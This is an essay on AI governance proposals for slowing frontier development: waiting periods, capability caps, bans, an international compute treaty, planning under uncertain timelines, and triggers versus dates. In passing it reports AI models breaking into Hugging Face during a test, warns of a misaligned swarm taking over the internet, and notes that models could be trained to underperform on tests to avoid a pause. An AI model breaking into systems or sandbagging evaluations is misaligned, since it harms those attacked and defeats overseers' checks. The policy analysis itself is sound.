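On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". The statement asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked for preparations, not yet for a change of pace. The letter therefore doesn't specify what would trigger such a change or who would enforce it.

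Another signatory, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei wrote that two things had convinced him. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. And a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, equally misaligned but more capable, might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. He proposed three steps:

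- outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors do;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with governments helping where the law makes such agreements difficult;
- democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

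*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a law whose most novel element is a wait before a company may use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He said the company might lengthen the wait over time. Anthropic had also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January.

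A 14-day wait to use a new model delays a company's research by less than 14 days, because its researchers keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make research 1.5 times as fast, the work they do in those two weeks would have taken a little over nine days with it, so they lose less than five days. They would lose 20 to 30 days in a wait of 60 to 90 days. If the new model would make research ten times as fast, they would lose nearly 13 days in the short wait and 54 to 81 in the longer one. Waiting periods therefore slow research only a little at first, but much more during an intelligence explosion, when each model is far better than the last.

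They would also set a legal minimum for what Ord calls generation time, which would rule out growth to infinity but not very fast growth. With a 14-day wait, AI research could go through at most 26 generations a year, and with a 90-day wait, only four. The minimum wouldn't apply to improvements people make to the software around an existing model.

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the offer hopelessly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would then add at most 12 weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add about a year to a year and a half, but no company has adopted them.

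### Limits on how far, and not only how fast

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how capable a superintelligence may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more able. Altman and Brockman don't propose a first limit, anyone to check compliance, or a penalty.

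One proposed metric is perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. It is easy to calculate, but the later stages of training can make a model much better at research without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A limit on perplexity might therefore fail to prevent some of the improvements that matter most.

In the podcast of 6 December, Altman said he wasn't very confident that "full" recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and that there would have to be limits on how fast and how far it could go. He thought this mattered more than letting everybody use a model before a company uses it for automated research, which sounds like a reference to waiting periods. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called this a regretful conclusion and wanted all laboratories to share the same limits. Altman is right that a delay doesn't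 change where AI ends up, but he has not yet put a number on his limits or started following them, as Amodei has with his rule.

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, introduced in California on 8 December, would cap the share of computing power that the biggest companies may use for frontier research and impose a waiting period. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who have advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026). They think the cap would slow research immediately, while the waiting period would work better once AI has taken over the research. At best, they think the two together might gain about a year. The bill does not yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the waiting period.

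They also describe a large loophole. The cap and the wait cover only models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Algorithms may already be improving so fast that a new model just under this limit would be better than the larger, older models a company could use while it waited. The company could then do its research with the smaller model and obey the law without slowing down much.

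### Bans and a treaty

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, and Reason argues in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that existing systems already have them. The bill has not passed. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, as a priority for the next Congress.

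An American ban would not bind anyone else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky helped to found, has therefore drafted a treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with rules that depend on the size of a training run:

- nobody may carry out a run of more than 10^24 operations;
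- a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs the coalition's approval and monitoring;
- a smaller run needs no permission.

The treaty's upper threshold is very strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much compute as the threshold allows. SB 27 would exempt training runs ten times larger than the largest the treaty allows.

To enforce the limits, members would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and inspect any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise make the thresholds ineffective. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as one estimate suggests, then in just over two years a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what used to take 10^25. Scher and colleagues draw on the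 precedent of nuclear and chemical weapons research, but the research restrictions are probably the weakest part of the plan, because an algorithm can be sent by email and is much harder to track than chips.

### Will any of it start in time?

| Measure | What triggers it | Who enforces it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Company size, or a serious incident | State attorney general | Law since January 2026 |
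| RAISE Act (New York) | Revenue over $500 million, or a critical incident | State attorney general | Law from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act powers | A general-purpose model on the European market | European Commission | In force since August 2026 |
| White House accord | Agreed dates, the first on 31 December 2026 | Nobody | Voluntary |
| US and China hotline | An AI incident | Nobody | Announced |
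| FRONTIER Act | Evaluation of an advanced model | Commerce Department | Bill |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Commerce Department | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Use or release of a model, or growth in capabilities | Commerce Department | Draft, mostly starting after 18 months |
| SB 27 (California) | A year's research spending over $1 billion | State attorney general | Bill, starting April 2027 |
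| Anthropic's 14-day wait | A new frontier model | Anthropic | Voluntary |
| Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait | A new frontier model | Government | Proposal |
| OpenAI's limits | A capability threshold | Not specified | Proposal |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence or "precursor" traits | Federal government | Bill |
| Research institute's treaty | A training run over 10^22 operations | Coalition led by the US and China | Draft |

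Kokotajlo's median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is now May 2027, and his colleagues' medians fall later that year. Even if Trump signed the SAFE AI Act on the first day of the new Congress, most of its measures would not begin until July 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. July 2028 would have been early enough under the later dates Lifland gave in August. How long a regulator can take to set up depends heavily on which of these forecasts is more accurate.

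The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get the power to issue emergency orders, but the government evaluators who could provide the information needed to decide when to use it would arrive much later. The auditors that companies are hiring under the accord might provide that information in the meantime, though the companies choose and pay them.

SB 27 would start on 1 April 2027, which would be very quick for a legislature but only a month before Kokotajlo's date. Independent checks on the companies' figures would not begin until October 2028, so for the first 18 months the state would have to rely largely on the companies' own accounts of how they used their chips.

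### Would a pause buy useful time?

Amodei thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because researchers could have done little with the extra time. The models of that time could neither act coherently in the world nor deceive anyone very well, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models go wrong in ways that researchers can learn from. He believes an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The delay would also give the public more time to decide how it wants the technology used.

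Anthropic's own six-week delay offers a little evidence that engineers can use extra time productively when their company gives them the work to do. Amodei said that putting off pretraining had allowed the company to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. But the figure doesn't measure how serious the issues were, and it is much easier to tell whether a security flaw has been fixed than whether a model has been aligned.

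Amodei nevertheless opposes a general pause, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable". He believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not be built safely. Scher and colleagues disagree mainly about safety. They argue that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence and that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. They would halt progress for decades if necessary.

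Häggström illustrates the disagreement with a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 wouldn't make the driver safe, and he now thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85. The comparison fits if the edge is a fixed level of capability that people can't recognise. But slowing down could be enough if it lets the driver see further, as Amodei expects research on each new model to do. There isn't much evidence on how quickly researchers' understanding would improve, so it's unclear which case applies.

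The most common objection to slowing down is that rivals would keep going. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares the companies to players in a game where each does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. A company that slows down alone loses ground. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Laws are the usual solution because they bind everyone at once, which explains why the heads of competing companies are asking for limits on themselves.

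If one country pauses AI development by law, companies in other countries can still catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company might do so only about six months into an American pause. The gap may since have narrowed. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put the best downloadable Chinese model about three months behind the best public models. An agreement between the two countries without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. These figures cover only the time a rival needs to reach the point where the others stopped. It is unclear how much longer the rival would then take to reach superintelligence, so a pause might postpone the singularity for longer than these estimates.

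Amodei proposes to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while negotiating, because the further ahead American companies are, the longer they can wait without being overtaken. China may see the same policy as a reason not to cooperate. The treaty would instead give up the American lead in exchange for verified limits on both sides. If inspectors could verify those limits, there would be much less reason for Amodei's worry about authoritarian states getting there first. The treaty proposal acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist.

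Critics also fear that a pause would concentrate power in governments or in the companies that helped write the rules. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Trump adviser David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to suit itself. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) describes the plan's reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

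The charge has some basis. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, might make it harder than before to stop a dangerous model, and looked like a victory for the company's business interests. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part. Amodei's November plan is harder to explain as self-interest, since he now says that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. A waiting period would also most disadvantage the company whose AI helps research most, which in late 2026 may well have been Anthropic. Audits and evaluators could still be a heavy burden on smaller competitors, but exempting companies below a certain size,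 as New York does and SB 27 would, deals with much of that problem.

Governments are a more serious worry, especially under a treaty. A council that began with only the United States and China would decide who could train which models and would inspect large collections of chips around the world. Scher and colleagues concede that this creates some opportunities for authoritarian rule but think the danger is smaller than on the present course. That is plausible if the alternative is one company or country getting a superintelligence to itself. But if superintelligence turns out to be far off, the world will have built a powerful inspection system without an urgent need for it.

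Chips could also accumulate during a pause. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year while companies were not allowed to use them for larger models, a two-year pause would end with four times as many chips. A company that used them all on the first day could make in one step an increase in scale that would otherwise have taken two years. Ord sees danger in such large steps between models, so a pause that ended this way might be worse than no pause.

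The limits could be lifted gradually. The treaty allows its members to change the thresholds, so they could raise them a little at a time, testing the models at each level before going on. Altman and Brockman's thresholds are meant to work in a similar way. But the limits would have to hold when members were most tempted to break them, since every member would have the chips for a much larger model and would know that the others had them too.

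A pause also requires some way of deciding when to resume development. A public statement in late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, called for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, along with strong public support. Scientists have no agreed test for safety and control. Without one, a pause might end when a government changed or a company ran short of money, regardless of what researchers had learned.

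## How should anyone plan for a deadline that may never arrive?

A plan for the singularity has to account for the possibility that it arrives before anyone is ready and the possibility that it never arrives. A single forecast date leaves out both. A rough range of dates, with a probability for each, is more useful because it shows how much an earlier start or a shorter programme would help.

### An invented timetable

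The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose it is the end of 2026, and a government wants to finish its preparations before the singularity arrives. The chance that it arrives is 25% by the end of 2030, 50% by the end of 2036 and 60% by the end of 2041. There is a 25% chance that it never arrives, which leaves 15% for the years after 2041.

| Programme | Ends | Chance of being late |
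|---|---|---|
| Ten years, begun now | 2036 | 50% |
| Ten years, begun five years later | 2041 | 60% |
| Four years, begun now | 2030 | 25% |
| Four years, begun five years later | 2035 | About 46% |
| Ten years, begun now, with every arrival postponed by five years | 2036 | About 29% |

The approximate figures assume that arrival is equally likely in each year from 2031 to 2036. If arrival is delayed by five years, a programme that ends in 2036 is late only if the original date was 2031 or earlier. The chance of that is 25% plus a sixth of the next 25%, or about 29%.

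Waiting five years to begin the ten-year programme raises its chance of being late by only 10 percentage points, from 50% to 60%. The same wait raises the four-year programme's chance of being late by 21 points. Delay does the most damage to work that people could have finished soon, which is a good reason to begin with short projects and to split long ones into parts that are useful separately.

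Postponing the singularity by five years helps the ten-year programme twice as much as starting it five years sooner. Kokotajlo uses this reasoning in Axios' *First look* (2026), saying that delaying superintelligence would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems it brings. In *AI 2040*, a scenario from his group, the AI Futures Project, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. But the example leaves out the drawbacks of a real pause and the chance that it wouldn't hold.

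The example also treats a programme that is 90% complete as a failure, which is wrong for some work. If a government is fitting germ-killing lights in public buildings, half the lights give roughly half the protection. If all the work were like this, and arrival were equally likely at any time within each period, the ten-year programme would on average be about 73% complete in time if it began now and 53% if it began five years later. The delay would then reduce the result by 20 points instead of 10. A treaty is different, since six years of negotiation may be worth nothing until the parties sign.

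The government can also waste money on preparations, because in a quarter of the cases the singularity never comes. It wastes less if the preparations have other uses. Lights that stop a laboratory-made pathogen also stop influenza, but a legal code for superintelligent machines would serve no other purpose.

### Objections to thinking in deadlines

Some people doubt that there will be a single moment to prepare for, because AI may change the world gradually. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that the effects may be gradual only at first. A better reply, which doesn't depend on a sudden jump later, is that gradual change replaces one deadline with many. A country that hands its power grid to AI a little at a time still reaches a year when nobody is left who can run it by hand. Planners could drop the single date and ask when each decision will become hard to reverse.

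Preparing for the future may also take money and attention from people who are suffering now. According to the description of Into AI Safety's podcast episode *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, arguments about the singularity have redirected hundreds of millions in funding away from proven interventions. Thorstad would rather people focus on poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarianism. Donors with fixed budgets do face this tradeoff, because money that pays an alignment researcher can't also buy malaria nets. But much of the work governments might do would help with both present and future problems. Officials who know enough to inspect a frontier model can also inspect the software that rejects people for jobs. People who take the singularity seriously can also neglect to prepare society for it. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* says there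 are detailed plans for building and aligning powerful AI but little discussion of such preparation.

A government can also use urgency as an excuse to race for superintelligence if it believes everything depends on who gets it first, or to claim emergency powers if it believes disaster is close. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan (2025) accuses the industry's "prophets" of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it.

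The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue against emergency measures in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They give three signs that a measure is extraordinary: it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened, burdens people who wouldn't cause the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. The more of these signs apply, the stronger the justification should be. They recall that the American government once restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer under an arms export law for releasing some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

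Kapoor and Narayanan also supply the best reply to this objection, warning that governments that don't invest in defences through normal lawmaking may later be forced into harsher and less effective measures. An early law, which legislators have time to debate and amend, makes emergency powers less tempting. Believing in a deadline also doesn't commit anyone to a race. Kokotajlo and the research institute that drafted the treaty both expect superintelligence to be decisive, yet they want the leading countries to agree to slow down.

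People stop listening when a predicted date passes and nothing happens. In the invented example, a campaigner who warned of 2030 would turn out wrong three times in four, even though the probabilities were exactly right. Forecasters can address this by publishing the whole range of dates and saying beforehand what would count against it. Even that may not be enough, because a forecaster can be right about the technology and wrong about its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say this happened to Kokotajlo. In his 2021 essay on what 2026 would look like, his predictions about AI itself proved "eerily accurate", but those about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he later conceded. This is only one forecaster's record, but it is a problem for planners, who need to know about the effects.

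The last objection is that rules written early may not fit the technology that arrives. David Collingridge, a British scholar, described the general problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee what it will do. By the time they can see what it does, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

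AI regulation already offers some examples. A law that classifies all uses of AI in insurance as high-risk puts the same burden on software that reads scanned forms as on software that refuses claims. If a law recognises only two kinds of decision, fully automated and not, companies have little reason to invent better forms of human oversight that fall in between.

Collingridge assumed that changing a technology late would be difficult but possible. If people might lose the ability to correct mistakes altogether, they should be willing to make more mistakes early. This argument supports only rules that a legislature can easily revise. Some kinds of rule also stay useful longer than others. A duty to report accidents will still make sense in ten years, whatever AI looks like then, but a threshold set at a certain number of arithmetic operations may be outdated in two years.

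Waiting for evidence doesn't resolve the dilemma. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes California governor Gavin Newsom, who insisted on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill. That is a sensible standard for harms people can survive and learn from, but the only conclusive evidence of an irreversible loss of control would be the loss itself. *Radical Optionality* adds that deep uncertainty makes it tempting to put off acting, but delay also has risks. The research organisation LawAI argues for "optionality", which means preparing governments to respond well in a broad range of scenarios. Its argument partly assumes that AI might bring a transition as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, so anyone who rejects that premise has less reason to hurry.

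### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object to preparing for a single event at all. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. They use "normal" to describe a technology like electricity, which changed almost everything, but over decades and under human control.

In their account, a new capability affects society only after four stages. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organisations rearrange themselves to get the full benefit. The last stage is the slowest. When factory owners first got electricity, they put electric motors where the steam engines had been and gained little. The gains came about forty years later, after they laid out their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

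Their early evidence on AI fits this pattern. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis did well in the developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't noticed the illness. Those figures come from before AI agents could do much useful work. But in a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) reports that the accuracy of AI agents rose dramatically over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

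He concludes that nothing a company achieves in the lab can suddenly put everyone out of work. He treats recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy and superintelligence as separate achievements, none of which guarantees another. A machine that had built its own successor would still have to wait for clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years.

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their position. In 2025 they rejected the idea of a fast takeoff and saw no need to plan for one. In the July talk, Narayanan said their framework holds unless and until there is some discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. By November, they and Bommasani had founded STABL, a research organisation meant partly to give early warning of such a discontinuity (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*). They give AI agents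 open-ended research problems, because most existing tests use tasks with easily checked answers. So far, expert reviewers have firmly rejected the papers the agents wrote.

One of Narayanan's supporting claims no longer holds. He said in July that language models seemed nowhere close to the great surprising insights of human science, with a few possible exceptions in narrow fields. Three months later came the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which used a completely new construction. His argument about slow adoption still stands, because a proof doesn't change how institutions such as hospitals are organised.

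Its weaker point is the claim that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during a test, so adoption played no part. AI companies are also the quickest to adopt their own products, so AI may feed back into AI research with fewer obstacles than it meets in other fields. Kapoor and Narayanan had conceded in May that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change. They could fairly add that the break-in might have been stopped by better defences at Hugging Face, which are the kind of protection they most want governments to build.

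Kapoor and Narayanan propose planning for *resilience*, a society's ability to absorb a shock and recover. Governments would pay hospitals, schools and power companies to find weaknesses in their systems before attackers do, and would have suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA. They contrast this with *nonproliferation*, keeping powerful AI in few hands. They think rivals can match the best models within months, so a defence that depends on nobody else having them will soon fail.

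Resilience also has deadlines, because people must build defences before an attack. It needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government had done little by May 2026. So they disagree with people who expect a singularity more about what to prepare for than about whether to start early.

They see no good compromise on who should have powerful AI. Restricting it might contain a superintelligence but would concentrate power in a few companies, while spreading it would help everyone else defend themselves but might let a superintelligence escape control. The two camps are closer than this suggests. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends keeping frontier AI available to many parties, and in AI Futures Project's scenario dozens of companies catch up with the leaders and all AI research is public. The hardest conflict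 is over models that anyone can download, since nobody can recall a copy after its release.

### How much can a small chance justify?

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, argues against Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and become capable enough to make the limits they describe irrelevant. That argument persuades only people who already expect the loop. Another reply, which assumes much less, is that even a small chance of a permanent loss justifies early work.

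In the invented example, starting the ten-year programme now instead of in five years changes the outcome in 10% of cases. If being late does a hundred times as much damage as the programme costs, starting now is worth ten times the cost. If the true chance of changing the outcome is 2%, starting now is worth twice the cost. At 0.1%, it is worth only a tenth of the cost, and waiting would be better.

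Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody knows which of these figures to use. There are no past singularities to count, as an insurer counts car accidents, and no agreed model for calculating the odds, as a poker player can from the rules. Expert estimates therefore differ by orders of magnitude, and people who do the calculation get whatever answer they began with. The damage is just as uncertain, since a restriction meant to prevent a catastrophe might make one more likely. They add that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of a belief that reasonable people can reject.

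This is a good reason to ignore the decimal places in these estimates, but governments still have to decide what to do, because doing nothing is also a bet. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend favouring policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be false. Cheap preparations that a government can abandon meet this standard even when the chance of needing them is low. A government can cancel an unnecessary programme in 2032, but if it hasn't started a necessary one by then, it can't recover the years of preparation it missed.

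The argument from permanent loss also counts against preparations that are hard to undo, such as a worldwide inspection body with power over computing, which might never give that power up. Justifying such a body requires good evidence that the danger is likely as well as severe. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) argues that dismissing the expectation of superintelligence would be wrong because many well-informed people hold it, including some with impressive forecasting records. That is enough to justify the cheap preparations, but an expert's reputation is not the kind of evidence needed to justify a permanent world authority.

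Thorstad draws nearly the opposite policy conclusions from his doubts about rapid growth. For example, he thinks windfall clauses, in which a company promises to share profits above some enormous level, remain important but become less urgent if AI won't soon make a few companies fantastically rich. This seems too relaxed, because a windfall clause costs almost nothing if the profits never come, and it is far easier to get a company to sign one before it has the money.

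He also thinks that anyone who warns of an existential catastrophe without assuming a singularity has three more things to show. If AI develops slowly, other groups have time to compete with the leader and people have time to react, so it is harder to explain how one AI could take over. If AI is only moderately powerful, it is harder to explain how it could destroy humanity, since even deliberately using every nuclear weapon would probably not do that. If the danger is distant, today's safety research may not apply to future AI, much as safety tools for the rule-based programs of earlier decades are largely useless for neural networks. Later generations would also know more, have more money and perhaps face fewer other emergencies, so it might be better to leave the problem to them.

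The demand for an explanation of how moderately powerful AI could destroy humanity is the most serious of these, and the November forecasts don't provide that explanation. The advice to leave the problem to later generations is weaker than it was when Thorstad wrote, because slow growth doesn't imply a distant danger. Several of the methods that predict superhuman AI researchers in 2027 assume only steady progress. If these methods are roughly right, today's safety researchers are already working on something close to the AI that matters, and the problem can't be left to a later generation.

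### Dates and triggers

A law can take effect on a fixed date or when something measurable happens. Dates are simple, and everyone knows when they have passed. But a date based on one forecast will be wrong if AI advances faster or slower than predicted, and a burdensome rule may take effect for a danger that never appears. A *trigger* tied to what AI can do avoids both problems. In the quarter of the invented cases where the singularity never comes, the trigger might never go off, and the only work required would be preparing the rule.

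A trigger is useful only if the response takes less time than the warning gives. A regulator with trained staff could halt a training run within days of a bad test result, but it couldn't hire and train those staff in days. Slow work such as hiring experts, negotiating treaties and building defences should therefore start on a set date, preferably an early one, while triggers suit rules that would have serious drawbacks if applied too soon.

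Choosing what to measure is difficult. Narayanan and Kapoor planned a warning system that would show when AI agents had crossed the thresholds for transforming particular fields. They regard crossing a threshold as necessary for real effects, but not always sufficient. A test of programming puzzles might set off a warning years too early, because AI does best on work a computer can check. A test of open-ended research is closer to what matters, but it needs expert judges, who may take months or disagree. Companies could also train models to do badly on a test if passing it would bring a pause.

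Ord's list of possible restrictions on self-improvement includes speed limits on capability gains per month and enforced pauses at particular levels. Generation time could be a third kind of trigger. Its advantage is that regulators could measure it in days, without deciding how intelligent a system is.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one round of AI building better AI takes 180 days and each later round takes 30% less time than the one before. The first five rounds take 180, 126, 88, 62 and 43 days, and all the rounds together, however many there are, fit into 600 days. A trigger set to go off when a round takes less than 90 days would do so at the end of the third round, on day 394, with about 206 days left. Set at 60 days, it would go off on day 499, with about 101 left. Real rounds would presumably stop shrinking at some point, but the warning could still be much too short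 for a parliament to act. Regulators would also have to define a round carefully, because a company can rewrite the software around a model in an afternoon without building a new generation of AI.

Using more than one kind of trigger would make evasion harder. A company that split its progress into many small models might stay under a limit on each step, but its generation time would fall. A company that released one huge improvement a year would have a long generation time but fail a capability test.

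### Measures that every side can accept

In November 2025, the people behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* published a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. One side expected superintelligence within about a decade and the other expected gradual economic growth. An AI-generated abstract of the statement by Kapoor and colleagues nonetheless lists several policies that they share:

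- keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own;
- making developers disclose more, with independent auditors to check them;
- giving governments the ability to track what AI can do;
- preventing recursive self-improvement that nobody is monitoring.

The last item is the most surprising, since Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence. But monitoring it takes few resources and would help settle which side is right. A company could report how much of its research AI does, how much computing power that uses, and how long each generation lasts.

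Narayanan and Kapoor's list of "no regret" policies adds technical expertise in government, legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, mandatory accident reporting, and more international cooperation. It also includes early warning systems and defences against known dangers. A hospital that can keep working after a cyberattack is better off whether the attacker is a criminal using a downloaded model or a new superintelligence. Such defences might not hold for long against a superintelligence, but they would hold against many of the weaker systems that come first.

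None of these measures requires agreement on a date, but some take years, so a government that waits to find out who was right may finish them too late.
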